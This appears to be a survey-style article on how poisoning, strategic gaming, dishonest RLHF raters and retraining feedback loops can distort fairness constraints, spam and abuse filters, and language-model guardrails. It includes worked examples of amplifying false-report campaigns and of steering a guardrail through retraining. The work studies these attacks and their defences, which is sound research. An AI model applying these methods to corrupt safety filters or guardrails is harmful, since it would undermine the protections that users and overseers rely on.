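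The worst case for equal opportunity is harder to dismiss. It needs only a 10% minority and 1% poison, and the most effective attack on COMPAS in Chang and colleagues' experiments used the same basic method, adding rare labels to the smaller group. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) suggests that the problem is common in standard datasets. It trained 18 classifiers on each of several datasets and calculated how far measurement errors could change their apparent fairness. Every fairness measure except demographic parity was highly sensitive to errors of a realistic size. These are also worst cases, but for existing datasets instead of invented populations.

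Konstantinov and Lampert accept that their attacker is mainly of theoretical interest. They call for models of corruption broad enough to cover real problems but narrow enough to allow a guarantee. They also point out that their limits apply to a developer with only one dataset of unknown quality, so a small trusted set, like the one FR-Train uses, could allow better results.

### Random decisions about people

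Someone refused a loan by a random draw could reasonably object that an identical applicant got one. A lender may also struggle to explain the decision to a customer or a court. The defence protects overall accuracy by placing the errors on the smaller group. In the example with 500 minority applicants, all of the roughly 36 people wrongly refused belong to the minority, because the attacker distorted that group's rate.

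One reply is that fair training methods already use chance. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, 2026) describes a classic method that produces a randomised classifier. But this shows only that researchers accept the practice, and the applicants may not.

A developer can sometimes remove the randomness from a classifier's decisions. Blanc shows that if no single set of features is common in the population, a learner can fix the random choices in advance with little effect on accuracy. An applicant who applied twice with the same details would then get the same answer. Blanc's proof doesn't include a fairness constraint, so a developer who had one would need to check that the fixed choices still satisfied it. The choices would also still be arbitrary, even though they no longer changed between applications.

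A fairness constraint that allows a small gap between groups may be easier to defend against poisoning. In the example, the poison creates a measured gap of 8.3 points, so a lender that tolerated 10 points could keep the perfect classifier. But it would also accept a classifier with a real gap of that size.

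## People who adapt to a fairness rule

Anyone can change their own features without the access to a developer's data that an attacker needs to alter training records. Students retake exams and borrowers open extra credit lines because they know what a college or a bank looks at. Even if none of them mean harm, together they can make a classifier with a fairness constraint treat two groups less equally than one without the constraint would.

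### A game between a rule-maker and its applicants

Strategic classification is the study of classifiers whose subjects change their features, at a cost, to get a better decision. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, set it out as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier. Contestant sees it and can then change features before Jury judges them. If acceptance is worth 1 and rejection 0, a person with features x chooses the new features, x′, that maximise:

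f(x′) − c(x, x′)

Here f is the decision and c is the cost of the change. A rejected person therefore changes their features if they can reach an acceptable set at a cost below 1, and an accepted person changes nothing. Jury wants the final decisions to match what people deserved based on their original features.

Hardt and colleagues give the example of a school that favours children from homes with many books, because such children tend to do well. Parents who learn of this can buy an attic full of unread books. The paper calls this gaming and describes it as "not dishonest or against the rules".

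Jury can allow for gaming in advance. In an example from *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020), everyone can add exactly two points by gaming, so Jury publishes a pass mark of 52 instead of the true 50 and still judges everyone correctly. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method that comes close to the best possible accuracy when the costs of gaming have a simple form, such as the price of the extra books. For arbitrary costs, they prove that even getting close is computationally intractable in general. Their method also beat a standard classifier on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, even when spammers gamed only a little and the estimated costs were somewhat wrong.

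In the game, changing a feature never makes a person better qualified, so the game leaves out honest improvement such as paying off debt. Gaming a credit score mainly evades the credit check, but it also exploits the fairness constraint if the applicant deliberately uses an opportunity that the constraint created. Suppose a lender raises its cutoff to narrow the gap between two groups, and a credit-repair firm sells quick score boosts to people who now fall just short. The firm may care only about its fees, but it profits from the constraint and widens the gap again.

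### How a fair classifier becomes less fair

Suppose a lender gives each applicant a score from 1 to 5, and the scores in two groups are as follows.

| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, per 100 people | 10 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 10 |
| Group B, per 100 people | 10 | 30 | 45 | 10 | 5 |

The lender's most accurate cutoff is 4, which accepts 60 people from group A and 15 from group B, a demographic parity gap of 45 points. To narrow the gap, the lender raises the cutoff to 5. It now accepts 10 from group A and 5 from group B, a gap of 5 points.

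If everyone can raise their score by one point, the fair cutoff of 5 accepts everyone whose true score is at least 4, and the gap returns to 45. The original cutoff of 4 would have accepted everyone whose true score is at least 3, 80 from group A and 60 from group B, for a gap of only 20.

| Points that people can add | Gap with a cutoff of 4 | Gap with a cutoff of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 5 |
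| 1 | 20 | 45 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |

Letting everyone add a point has the same effect as lowering the cutoff by a point for honest applicants. With honest applicants, the gap is widest at a cutoff of 4 and narrower on either side. The lender narrowed the gap by raising the cutoff, but gaming effectively lowers the cutoff back to 4. If the lender had instead lowered the cutoff to 3, the gap would have been 20 points with honest applicants, and one point of gaming would have closed it.

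Estornell, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Unfairness Despite Awareness*, prove a general version. They compare the most accurate cutoff with one that trades some accuracy for fairness, and they call the most that a person will spend on changing the score a budget. Their theorem assumes that:

- The classifier applies one cutoff on one score to both groups, and people can't lie about their group.
- Fairness means demographic parity, equal opportunity or equal acceptance rates among unqualified people.
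- Bigger changes cost more, and everyone has the same costs and budget.
- As the score rises, the share of people who are qualified passes a certain level only once, and so does the share who belong to the advantaged group. This gives the gap a single peak, as in the example.
- When fairness concerns only qualified or only unqualified people, group membership says nothing more about qualification once the score is known.

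Under these conditions, the fair classifier is less fair than the most accurate one over some range of budgets if and only if the fair classifier has the higher cutoff. Outside that range, the fair classifier may still be fairer, or people may be able to add so many points that both classifiers accept everyone.

A fair classifier tends to be stricter when much of the advantaged group scores just above the ordinary cutoff. In the example, half of group A has a score of 4. Raising the cutoff to 5 excludes these 50 people and only 10 from group B, so it narrows the gap effectively. But all 50 are then one point short, so they gain the most from gaming.

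The stricter classifier can also become the more accurate one. If everyone with a true score of 4 or 5 is qualified, the cutoff of 5 makes no mistakes once people can add a point, while the cutoff of 4 accepts 20 unqualified people from group A and 45 from group B.

For classifiers with several features, Estornell and colleagues mainly prove that reversals can happen for some populations and some costs of changing features, so they also ran experiments. They tested three kinds of classifier and two fair training methods on COMPAS and on data about law students and crime in local communities. Reversals were common on the law and crime data but infrequent on COMPAS, where the most predictive features are less closely related to race. A program calculated how people would change their features, so the experiments show what well-informed applicants could do, though real applicants might do less.

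### When gaming costs some people more

Members of one group may also find it harder to change their features. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) studies this case, with coaching for college entrance exams as its main example. Suppose students with a true score of at least 60 are qualified. Coaching can add up to 20 points for students in group A, but only up to 10 for those in group B, who have less money to spend on it. The college must publish one cutoff for everyone.

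| Published cutoff | Unqualified students accepted | Qualified students rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | Group A, true scores 50–59 | None |
| 75 | Group A, true scores 55–59 | Group B, true scores 60–64 |
| 80 | None | Group B, true scores 60–69 |

A cutoff below 70 or above 80 would only add mistakes. At any cutoff from 70 to 80, every applicant the college wrongly accepts is from the advantaged group, and every applicant it wrongly rejects is from the disadvantaged one. Hu and colleagues prove that this holds generally in their model, even when the college knows exactly what coaching costs each group.

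Under some simplifying assumptions, including evenly spread scores, the college's choice of cutoff depends on how the cost of gaining a point changes along the scale. If each point costs more towards the top, the college makes the fewest mistakes with the strictest of these cutoffs. Its only mistakes are then that it rejects some qualified students from the disadvantaged group.

Hu and colleagues show that trying to help group B by subsidising its coaching can leave both groups worse off. Suppose the college uses a cutoff of 70 because it wants above all to avoid rejecting qualified students. It then subsidises enough coaching for group B to add 15 points instead of 10, and raises the cutoff to 75. The college gains because it no longer accepts students from group A with true scores of 50 to 54. But it accepts the same students from group B as before, and most of those who already needed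 coaching now spend more on it, even with the subsidy. Students with true scores of 70 to 74, who needed no coaching before, now have to pay for some, and nobody in either group is better off. Hu and colleagues find that in many such cases the college and both groups would all prefer that nobody could game the exam.

### What qualified people pay

When a college raises its cutoff to offset gaming, it forces qualified students to game too. Milli, Miller and colleagues measure this effect in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) with the social burden, which is the average minimum cost for a qualified person to get accepted. Suppose three qualified students have scores of 60, 70 and 80, and an extra point costs $10. A cutoff of 60 costs them nothing. A cutoff of 70 costs the first student $100, so the burden is about $33. A cutoff of 80 costs the first student $200 and the second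 $100, so the burden is $100.

Milli and colleagues prove that an institution can improve on the accuracy of a cutoff that ignores gaming only by increasing the burden on qualified people to show that they qualify. Their proof assumes that it takes more effort to look like someone who is more likely to be qualified, and no effort to look less qualified. Earlier researchers focused on the cutoff that is most accurate once people game it, which also imposes the heaviest burden of any cutoff worth considering. Milli and colleagues recommend weighing accuracy against burden, and often choosing an intermediate cutoff. A disaster relief agency, for example, can't afford to give much aid to people who don't need it, but those who do need it may be least able to prove it.

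A higher cutoff also widens the difference between groups. If two groups have the same scores but one pays κ times as much for each change, then:

difference in burden = (κ − 1) × burden on the advantaged group

If each point costs the second group $20 in the example, raising the cutoff from 70 to 80 increases the difference from $33 to $100.

The burden can also differ between groups when raising a score is equally hard for both. Milli and colleagues examined 301,536 US credit scores on a scale from 0 to 100. Lenders typically require a 58 for their best rates. Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs, so a higher cutoff always added more to the burden on black borrowers. The size of the difference depends on how hard each point is assumed to be to gain, but its direction comes from the data. None of the three standard fairness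 constraints would detect this difference, because they compare how often people are accepted, not how much effort it took them to qualify.

### Whether to publish the rule

A common argument for keeping credit scoring secret is that people can't easily game a rule they don't know. Hardt and colleagues reply that secrets leak, outsiders can often work out a rule from its decisions, and regulations sometimes require openness.

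Lv, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Partial Fairness Awareness*, compare keeping a fairness constraint secret, publishing it in full, and a compromise between the two. They argue that publishing the constraint lets advantaged applicants exploit it and causes the kind of reversal that Estornell and colleagues found. But Estornell and colleagues' theorem doesn't depend on anyone knowing about the constraint. An applicant with a score of 4 only needs to know that the cutoff is 5, not why the lender chose it. Hiding the constraint while publishing the cutoff would therefore not prevent the reversal. Lv and colleagues' own proofs concern a different system, in which the cutoff is higher for the advantaged group than for the disadvantaged group.

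They also argue that secrecy harms qualified people and makes them waste effort. Suppose the real cutoffs are 70 for group A and 50 for group B, but everyone thinks there is a single cutoff of 60. People in group A who raise their scores to 60 are rejected. Someone in group B with a score of 45 adds 15 points when 5 would have been enough. If that person can add only 10, they may not apply, although they could have passed. The formal proof is less convincing than this example because it counts qualified people in group B as rejected when they aim for 60, even though a score of 60 would get them accepted.

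In the compromise, the lender publishes a list of fairness constraints that it might be using, but not which one it has chosen. Applicants start with a belief about how likely each constraint is and update it after every decision:

new belief in a constraint ∝ old belief × (probability of the decision under that constraint)^η

When η is 1, this is Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence. A smaller η means slower learning. Lv and colleagues prove that applicants eventually identify the true constraint, provided the candidate constraints lead to different patterns of decisions, so the compromise only delays disclosure. In one simulation with η at 0.01, the demographic parity gap rose from 0.170 after 5 rounds to 0.188 after 40, and it was wider when applicants learned faster. The measure of how many qualified people the lender accepted also rose, from 0.545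 to 0.573.

In the main experiments, the compromise produced smaller gaps than full publication on four datasets. But η was only 0.002, so 40 decisions changed an applicant's beliefs less than one typical decision would under Bayes' rule. The simulated applicants had barely begun to learn which constraint applied, so these results are weak evidence of what would happen once they knew.

Secrecy makes most sense for a feature that is easy to fake, such as the number of books in a house. Giving that feature less weight would also help, and would keep working after the rule became known. Secrecy also favors applicants with good contacts or paid advisers, who learn the rule first. Milli and colleagues mention high-achieving students from poor families who don't apply to selective colleges, apparently because they know less about these colleges. A secret rule could therefore create the unequal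 burdens that Hu and colleagues warn about.

Applicants also need to know a rule to challenge a decision that breaks it, and outsiders need to know it to check that a lender follows it. This matters especially for a fairness constraint, which is supposed to assure people of equal treatment. Publishing such constraints seems better than hiding them, although a lender that publishes its cutoff may have to raise it, which would increase the burden on qualified people.

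### Cutoffs drawn at random

A published cutoff also treats nearly identical people very differently. If the cutoff is 70 and people can add up to 10 points, someone with a score of 60 can get in by making the full effort, while someone with 59 cannot. Individual fairness requires that people with similar features receive similar treatment. Zuo and Khalili (2026), in *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification*, prove that, under mild conditions, any fixed cutoff violates this requirement unless it is low enough for everyone to pass. Similar people then differ both in the decision they receive and in the effort they make to get it.

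Zuo and Khalili propose drawing the cutoff at random. If the lender draws it evenly from between 55 and 65, someone with a score of 55 has no chance of acceptance. The chance rises by 10 percentage points with each extra point, reaching 100% at 65. A wider range makes the chance rise more gradually. They limit how concentrated the draw can be, then use linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to find the most accurate distribution within that limit.

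Zuo and Khalili measured individual unfairness as the largest difference in two people's chances of acceptance relative to the difference in their features. On artificial data based on US credit scores, random cutoffs reduced it from 4.42 to 0.10, while the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, fell only from 0.986 to 0.975. The F1 score fell much more on law school data, from 0.680 to 0.587, when unfairness was reduced from 3.16 to 0.56. The demographic parity gap in that data rose slightly, from 44 to 48 points, so treating similar individuals alike needn't make groups more equal. Their method can also limit that gap, but this lowers accuracy further.

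Their proofs assume that applicants respond to the cutoff actually drawn, so a lender would have to tell each applicant the cutoff before they prepared. If the lender drew it afterwards, applicants would have to guess how much effort to make, and the guarantee might not hold. As with other randomised classifiers, identical applicants can still get different decisions.

### Raters who misreport their preferences

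People can also adapt to the way a developer trains a language model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train models on the preferences of raters who compare pairs of answers. Some comparisons concern how cautious the model should be, so a rater who misreports a preference can shift a safety constraint. Unlike an outsider who poisons a dataset, the rater has permission to supply the data.

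*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two abstract features, which we can take to be detail and caution. One rater cares only about detail and the other only about caution. The developer estimates how much each rater values each quality, then chooses the answer with the highest total value.

| | Detail | Caution | Total value if both are honest | Total value if the first rater lies |
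|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced answer | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Detailed answer | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The first rater pretends to dislike caution as much as they like detail. The developer then chooses the detailed answer, which raises the value to the first rater from 0.5 to 0.75 and lowers the value to the second from 0.5 to zero. The second rater could use the same trick to replace a balanced answer with an overcautious one, which would make the model refuse harmless requests.

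*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes a similar incentive in standard training. When raters differ in ways the developer doesn't record, training in effect combines their preferences by a Borda count, an election in which voters rank the candidates and higher ranks earn more points. A voter can help a favourite by dishonestly ranking its strongest rival last.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a single dishonest rater can make the result of one existing training method almost arbitrarily bad. A method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by lying. Without further assumptions, any strategyproof method with k raters can deliver as little as 1/k of the achievable benefit, or a tenth with ten raters. The proof uses the theorem that a strategyproof voting rule must either always follow one particular voter or choose between only two fixed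 options.

### Training that gives raters less reason to lie

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method that limits what a rater can gain by misreporting. It estimates each rater's values separately and takes the median for each quality instead of the average. If five raters value caution at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, both the average and the median are 3. If the last rater claims 50 instead, the average rises to 12, but the median stays at 3. Because the estimates may be wrong, the method chooses the model that does best under the least favourable plausible values.

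The method is only approximately strategyproof, because estimation errors leave raters some room to gain by lying. The upper bound on that gain shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons per rater, so quadrupling the comparisons halves it. With enough raters and comparisons, the method approaches the best possible result. The guarantee assumes that the developer can adjust each quality of the model independently, which is doubtful for caution and helpfulness because more of one often means less of the other.

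A developer could also pay raters in a way that rewards honesty. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes older payment schemes that can encourage truthful answers even when nobody can check them. Kleine Buening and colleagues think paying raters is often impractical.

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) study how to combine people's reported preferences, leaving aside how to estimate them. They show that two simple methods are strategyproof in their model. One holds a separate vote on each pair of answers and counts only which answer each person prefers, so exaggerating has no effect. The other picks a person at random and follows that person's preferences. A developer can match the average effect of this second method with a single model.

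Ignoring how strongly people feel can also harm a minority. Suppose 60% of people would slightly prefer a model to refuse a certain medical question, and 40% badly need the answer. A vote would make the model refuse. Wojtowicz and colleagues also derive methods that limit the harm to any person or group, but those methods use the strength of people's preferences, which gives people a reason to exaggerate again.

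## Constraints that are retrained on the reactions they cause

When applicants adapt to a lender's cutoff, the lender's next batch of data describes people who have already adapted. If the lender retrains its classifier on that data, applicants adapt again, and the cycle continues. Spam filters and content filters go through a similar cycle when developers retrain them on what users mark as spam or report as abuse. An attacker who contributes to the training data can shift the constraint slightly at each retraining, and part of each shift may carry over into the next round.

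### Models that change their own data

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) sets out the standard theory of these cycles. The paper calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, if a bank predicts that a borrower will default, it charges more interest, which makes a default more likely.

They write θ for the numbers that define a model, and D(θ) for the data that appears once someone deploys it. The performative risk measures how well a model does on the data it brings about:

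performative risk of θ = average loss of model θ on data from D(θ)

Ordinary training optimizes θ on fixed data, but here each choice of θ also changes the data. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data it produces, so retraining returns the same model.

Perdomo and colleagues show the difference between a stable forecast and an optimal one with a coin whose odds depend on the forecast. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of heads is 70% plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. A forecast of 75% is stable, because the coin then lands heads 75% of the time. The optimal forecast is about 83%, even though the coin then lands heads only 77% of the time. The exaggeration makes the coin less random, which lowers the average squared error from 0.188 to 0.183.

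A filter can likewise be stable but far from the best one. If retraining no longer changes the filter, the developer knows only that it fits the data it currently receives, which it has helped to shape.

### When repeated retraining settles

Retraining doesn't always reach a stable model. Suppose an event happens whenever the forecast puts its probability below 50%, and never happens otherwise. A forecaster who retrains on the latest outcome will alternate between 0% and 100% forever.

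Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if ε < γ/β, where:

- ε is the sensitivity, which limits how far the data can move when the model's parameters change by one unit.
- γ is the strong convexity of the loss, which measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around the best model. A large γ holds the model in place when the data changes.
- β is the smoothness of the loss, which limits how fast its gradient can change as the model or the data changes. A large β allows the same change in the data to pull the model further.

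The proof compares two starting models. After one retraining, the distance between them is at most εβ/γ times what it was. If that factor is 0.8, ten retrainings reduce the distance to about 11% of the original. The condition can't be relaxed in general, because Perdomo and colleagues construct cases with ε at or above γ/β in which retraining never converges. Without strong convexity, retraining can fail to converge however weakly people react.

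The theorem assumes that the same model always produces the same data. An attacker who pushes equally hard in every round doesn't violate this assumption, so retraining still converges, but to a model that the attacker has shifted. Convergence is therefore not evidence that a constraint is sound.

### How retraining multiplies a small push

A hypothetical discussion site hides posts that its filter classifies as abusive, puts a warning on borderline ones, and retrains the filter every week on readers' reports. A warning makes readers more likely to report a post, so when the filter becomes stricter about a subject, readers report more posts about it the next week.

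An attacker wants the filter to hide harmless posts about a politician. Let the shift be the percentage of those posts that the filter wrongly hides. Each retraining carries over 0.8 of the last shift, and the attacker's false reports add one percentage point:

new shift = 0.8 × old shift + 1

The shift is 1 point after the first week, 1.8 after the second and 2.44 after the third. It settles at 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 points, because at that level the fifth that fades each week equals the point the attacker adds. The table shows how the result depends on the share carried over.

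| Share carried over | Shift after 10 weeks | Shift after 50 weeks | Where it settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 6.5 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 8.0 | 18.5 | 20 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 50.0 | Never |

The attacker makes the same effort in every row. As the share approaches 1, the final damage grows without limit, at least until the filter hides every such post. This is hard to predict from the first weeks. After ten weeks, the shifts for 0.9 and 0.95 differ by only 1.5 points, but the shift for 0.95 eventually becomes twice as large as the shift for 0.9.

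Recovery also slows as the share rises. If the attacker stops once the shift has settled, ten weeks of clean reports reduce the shift from 5 points to about 0.5 when the share is 0.8, but only from 20 points to 12 when the share is 0.95. At a share of 1, the shift remains until someone corrects it.

A more general bound follows from the convergence theorem, which Perdomo and colleagues state without an attacker. If an attacker can move each retrained model by at most a, the model ends up at most a/(1 − εβ/γ) away from the stable model it would otherwise have reached.

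### Genuine signals and steady attacks

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies the same kind of equation and is more optimistic about retraining. If 90% of what determines clicks on a platform is the platform's own ranking and 10% is item quality, retraining still settles on a ranking by quality, because quality doesn't depend on the model. Hardt calls anything that influences clicks independently of the model a stable signal.

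A steady campaign of false reports doesn't depend on the model either, so retraining amplifies it by the same factor as the genuine signal. This limits how much the campaign can distort a ranking. If honest reports contribute nine units and false ones contribute one, the ratio stays nine to one as both grow. A filter that hides everything above a fixed score is more exposed, because the scores grow while the threshold doesn't.

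Hardt also shows that a penalty on large predictions can control the loop. If δ is the strength of the penalty and r is the share carried over, the shift in the example settles at:

1 / (1 + δ − r)

With r at 0.8, a penalty of 0.2 halves the final shift from 5 points to 2.5. A large enough penalty makes retraining converge even when r is above 1. But the penalty shrinks genuine signals by the same proportion, so a filter with a fixed threshold would miss more real abuse.

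The feedback can be stronger on some subjects than others. If the share carried over is 0.9 for posts about elections and 0.5 for posts about gardening, the same campaign eventually does five times as much damage to the election posts. An attacker would therefore do the most damage by targeting the subjects on which readers react most strongly to the filter.

A developer can estimate the share from three consecutive models by dividing the later change in the shift by the earlier one. In the example, the shift rises from 1 to 1.8 and then to 2.44, so the estimate is 0.64 / 0.8 = 0.8. Hardt proves that this works when the outside influences stay constant. If they vary, the ratio no longer measures the feedback alone, so an attacker could spoil the estimate by reporting heavily in some weeks and lightly in others.

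### Fairness corrections that overshoot

People may also react to a model by leaving. *Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a service that makes one prediction for two groups, with 70% of its users in group A and 30% in group B. The most accurate single prediction suits group A better, so some members of group B leave. After one round, group A makes up 74% of users, and the next prediction suits group A even better. The only stable result is a service with no one left in group B.

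In this example, two groups of exactly equal size would both stay, but a group with 51% of users would gradually take over. An attacker could therefore determine which group survives by adding a few fake accounts, though Jin and colleagues don't consider an attacker.

A common fairness method gives extra weight to whichever group the model serves worst. Applying it at every retraining can keep the model from settling. In one example, a prediction of 1 would suit group A perfectly and −1 would suit group B. Each group grows when the prediction moves towards the value that suits it. A prediction of 0.2 serves group B worse than group A, so the method gives B more weight and the next prediction is −0.2. That serves group A worse, so the prediction returns to 0.2, and the cycle never ends.

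Jin and colleagues propose a penalty on each group's squared loss instead, and prove that retraining with it converges if:

ε × (1 + (1 + 2ρℓ) × β/γ) < 1

Here ρ is the strength of the fairness penalty, ℓ is the largest possible loss, and the other symbols have much the same meaning as before. If β, γ and ℓ are all 1, the guarantee covers sensitivities up to 0.5 without a penalty, but only up to 0.25 when ρ is 1. So with a stronger fairness constraint, the guarantee holds only if people react less strongly. Retraining may still converge at higher sensitivities, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

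The method reduced the difference between groups in simulations with artificial data, credit records and images of handwritten digits. The image test used a small neural network, which the proof doesn't cover, and some of its runs were unstable.

### Corrupted data in every round

*On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Pollatos, Mandal and Radanovic, 2025) adds an attacker to the retraining loop. The system learns from rewards, and its actions change the environment it learns from, as a recommendation system changes its users' tastes. The attacker can corrupt a fixed share of the data in each round.

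Their defence changes how training averages the data. For each quantity, it finds the median, discards the share of values furthest from it, and averages the rest. They prove that retraining then comes close to a stable policy. The remaining error due to corruption grows with the square root of the corrupted share of the data, so reducing that share to a hundredth reduces this error to a tenth.

The test used a simulated agent moving around a grid of 64 squares. With 1% of the data corrupted and ordinary averaging, the agent's policy kept changing from one retraining to the next, and it changed more when the false rewards were larger. With the defence, the size of the false rewards made almost no difference. Corrupting a larger share of the data affected the agent both with ordinary averaging and with the defence. The corruption was random noise around a false value, so an attacker who adapted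 to the defence might do better.

Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, study a model that learns from successive batches of data, with a penalty for moving far from its previous version. The data doesn't react to the model, but the attacker can poison more than one batch. Hu and Duan prove that such methods can't guarantee convergence to the correct model if the attacker poisons a constant share of batches and pushes the model in a consistent direction, even if each push is limited in size. The defender can't distinguish these pushes from a real change in the data.

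A guarantee is possible if the attacker poisons only a fixed number of batches, however long the training continues, or adds limited noise that pushes in no particular direction. The weekly false reports in the earlier example are the harder case because they are small and frequent, and they always push the same way.

### Groups that coordinate their data

Many people acting together can steer a model without breaking into anything. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, model a company that trains on a mixture:

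training data = α × (the group's altered data) + (1 − α) × (everyone else's data)

Here α is the share of people who belong to the group. The paper concludes from theory and experiments that extremely small groups can have significant control over a platform's model.

In a strategy called signal planting, a small group may be able to control how a filter treats a phrase by supplying nearly all the data about it. Suppose 1% of a site's users add an unusual phrase to their posts and get all those posts labelled "abusive", while only one in 10,000 other posts contains the phrase. About 99% of the posts with the phrase then come from the group, so an accurate filter learns to treat the phrase as abuse. If the phrase is a rival movement's new slogan, the filter will hide that movement's posts.

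Most research on collective action concerns people whose aims are more sympathetic than an attacker's. The survey *Performative Prediction* (2023) mentions efforts to give little-known musicians more exposure on streaming services and to raise prices on ride-hailing platforms. *Soziale Grundlagen der Informatik*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports that in experiments with language models on freelancers' résumés, a group's success grew rapidly with the share of workers who took part.

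A group can also steer a model gradually. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) describes a strategy in which members choose their data so that the gradient, averaged over everyone's data, points towards the model they want. Each training step then moves the company's model in that direction.

Later work suggests that such groups are powerful but fragile. In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025), a group's success could fall from nearly 100% to nearly 25% when another group acted at the same time. *Sync or Sink* (2025) found that a group twice as large but with four times as many coordination errors could do worse than the smaller one. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) derives limits on success that a group can calculate with partial knowledge of what other groups are doing, and checks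 them on artificial and US Census data.

*Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) concludes that larger platforms may be more vulnerable than smaller ones. But *Test-Time Collective Action* (2026) points out that research in this field generally assumes the platform trains on the group's altered data. A platform that discards or checks the data before training would be harder to steer.

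### False reports and poisoned spam filters

False reporting campaigns against content moderation are well documented. In December 2021, Meta removed a network of accounts in Vietnam that had falsely reported activists and other critics of the government to get them taken off Facebook. The people behind it mostly used real and duplicate accounts and submitted hundreds or thousands of complaints against their targets, according to *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report* (Gleicher, 2021). Earlier that year, Meta had removed a separate Vietnamese group, E47, whose members reported posts they disliked (BusinessWorld).

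Some campaigns combine false reports with other methods. JURIST's *Meta announces removal of three state-linked fake account networks* (2023) describes an operation linked to the Bolivian government and ruling party that used fake accounts and mass reporting to suppress opposition figures.

These reports show that attackers try to turn moderation against harmless users. They don't show how many removals the false complaints caused or whether Meta trained its classifiers on those complaints, so they aren't evidence that retraining amplifies the effect of the attacks.

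Research on spam filters comes closer to showing a training loop. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make the SpamBayes filter useless. The attacker sends spam that contains many words from ordinary email. When users mark it as spam, the filter learns to block legitimate messages that contain those words. Checking the labels wouldn't help, because the users labeled the messages correctly. A more focused version of the attack stopped a victim from receiving particular emails.

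Attackers have also tried to manipulate filters in real use. Bursztein (2018), who worked on preventing abuse at Google, reported that the most common form of data poisoning observed there was "model skewing", in which attackers pollute training data to shift the boundary a classifier learns. Spammers usually want a filter to let more through, so this is stronger evidence that attackers can influence training than that they try to get harmless users blocked.

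### What carries over to language-model guardrails

A guardrail could go through the same cycle if its developer retrained it on users' messages or complaints without checking them, because its decisions would affect its later training data. Suppose 100 chemists and ten people with harmful aims ask about a toxic compound each week, so 9% of the questions are harmful. The guardrail blocks many of the questions, and half of the chemists switch to another product while everyone else keeps asking. Now 17% of the questions are harmful, and retraining could make the guardrail stricter about chemistry. An attacker could speed this up by sending harmful requests written in the style of ordinary chemists.

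This is only an analogy with the filters and services above. None of these studies measured how much of a guardrail's shift carries over from one retraining to the next, so the fivefold amplification in the example is not an estimate for any real product. Developers can also retrain a guardrail on examples they wrote or checked themselves, which largely breaks the feedback loop.

The original theorem doesn't apply directly to large neural networks either, because it requires the loss to be strongly convex in the model's weights, and theirs isn't. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) adapts the theory by letting the data depend on the network's predictions instead of its weights, but this still requires people's reactions to be limited. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that researchers have only recently begun to test the connection between performative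 prediction and adversarial attacks.

### Safeguards and what they cost

The most direct safeguard is to include trusted data in every retraining. In the example of the discussion site, suppose trusted examples, which pull the shift towards zero, make up a share τ of the training data. The shift then settles at:

(1 − τ) / (1 − 0.8 × (1 − τ))

With 20% trusted data, it settles at 2.2 points instead of 5, and with 50%, at 0.8. Trusted data works well because it weakens both the attacker's push and the feedback. But someone has to label it and keep it current. Old trusted examples slow the filter's learning about a new insult just as they slow the attack.

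Hardt proves a similar result for language models that train partly on text from their predecessors. If 20% of each round's data is fresh human text and the rest comes from the previous model, ten rounds remove about 89% of the original error. The error falls much more slowly if all the old data is kept. If half of each addition is fresh, cutting the error to a tenth takes about 100 times as many rounds. The proof assumes the fresh text is sound. If an attacker had planted something in that text, the model would converge to it just as reliably.

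A developer can also filter the data by source before training. *WAPP* (2026), which studies firewalls that learn their rules from live web traffic, does this to reduce the influence of untrusted traffic. On a discussion site, a similar filter might count reports only from established accounts. That would exclude reports from new fake accounts, but it would also exclude those from honest new users and do little against the real accounts used in Vietnam.

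Limiting how far the filter can move in each retraining delays the shift but doesn't stop it. In the example, the shift passes 4.5 points in week 11 without a limit. If the filter can move by at most 0.1 points a week, it reaches that level in week 45. The limit would also make the filter slower to adapt to new kinds of abuse. To cap the total damage, the developer would have to limit the filter's distance from a fixed, trusted version, and any adaptation beyond that distance would then need a manual review.

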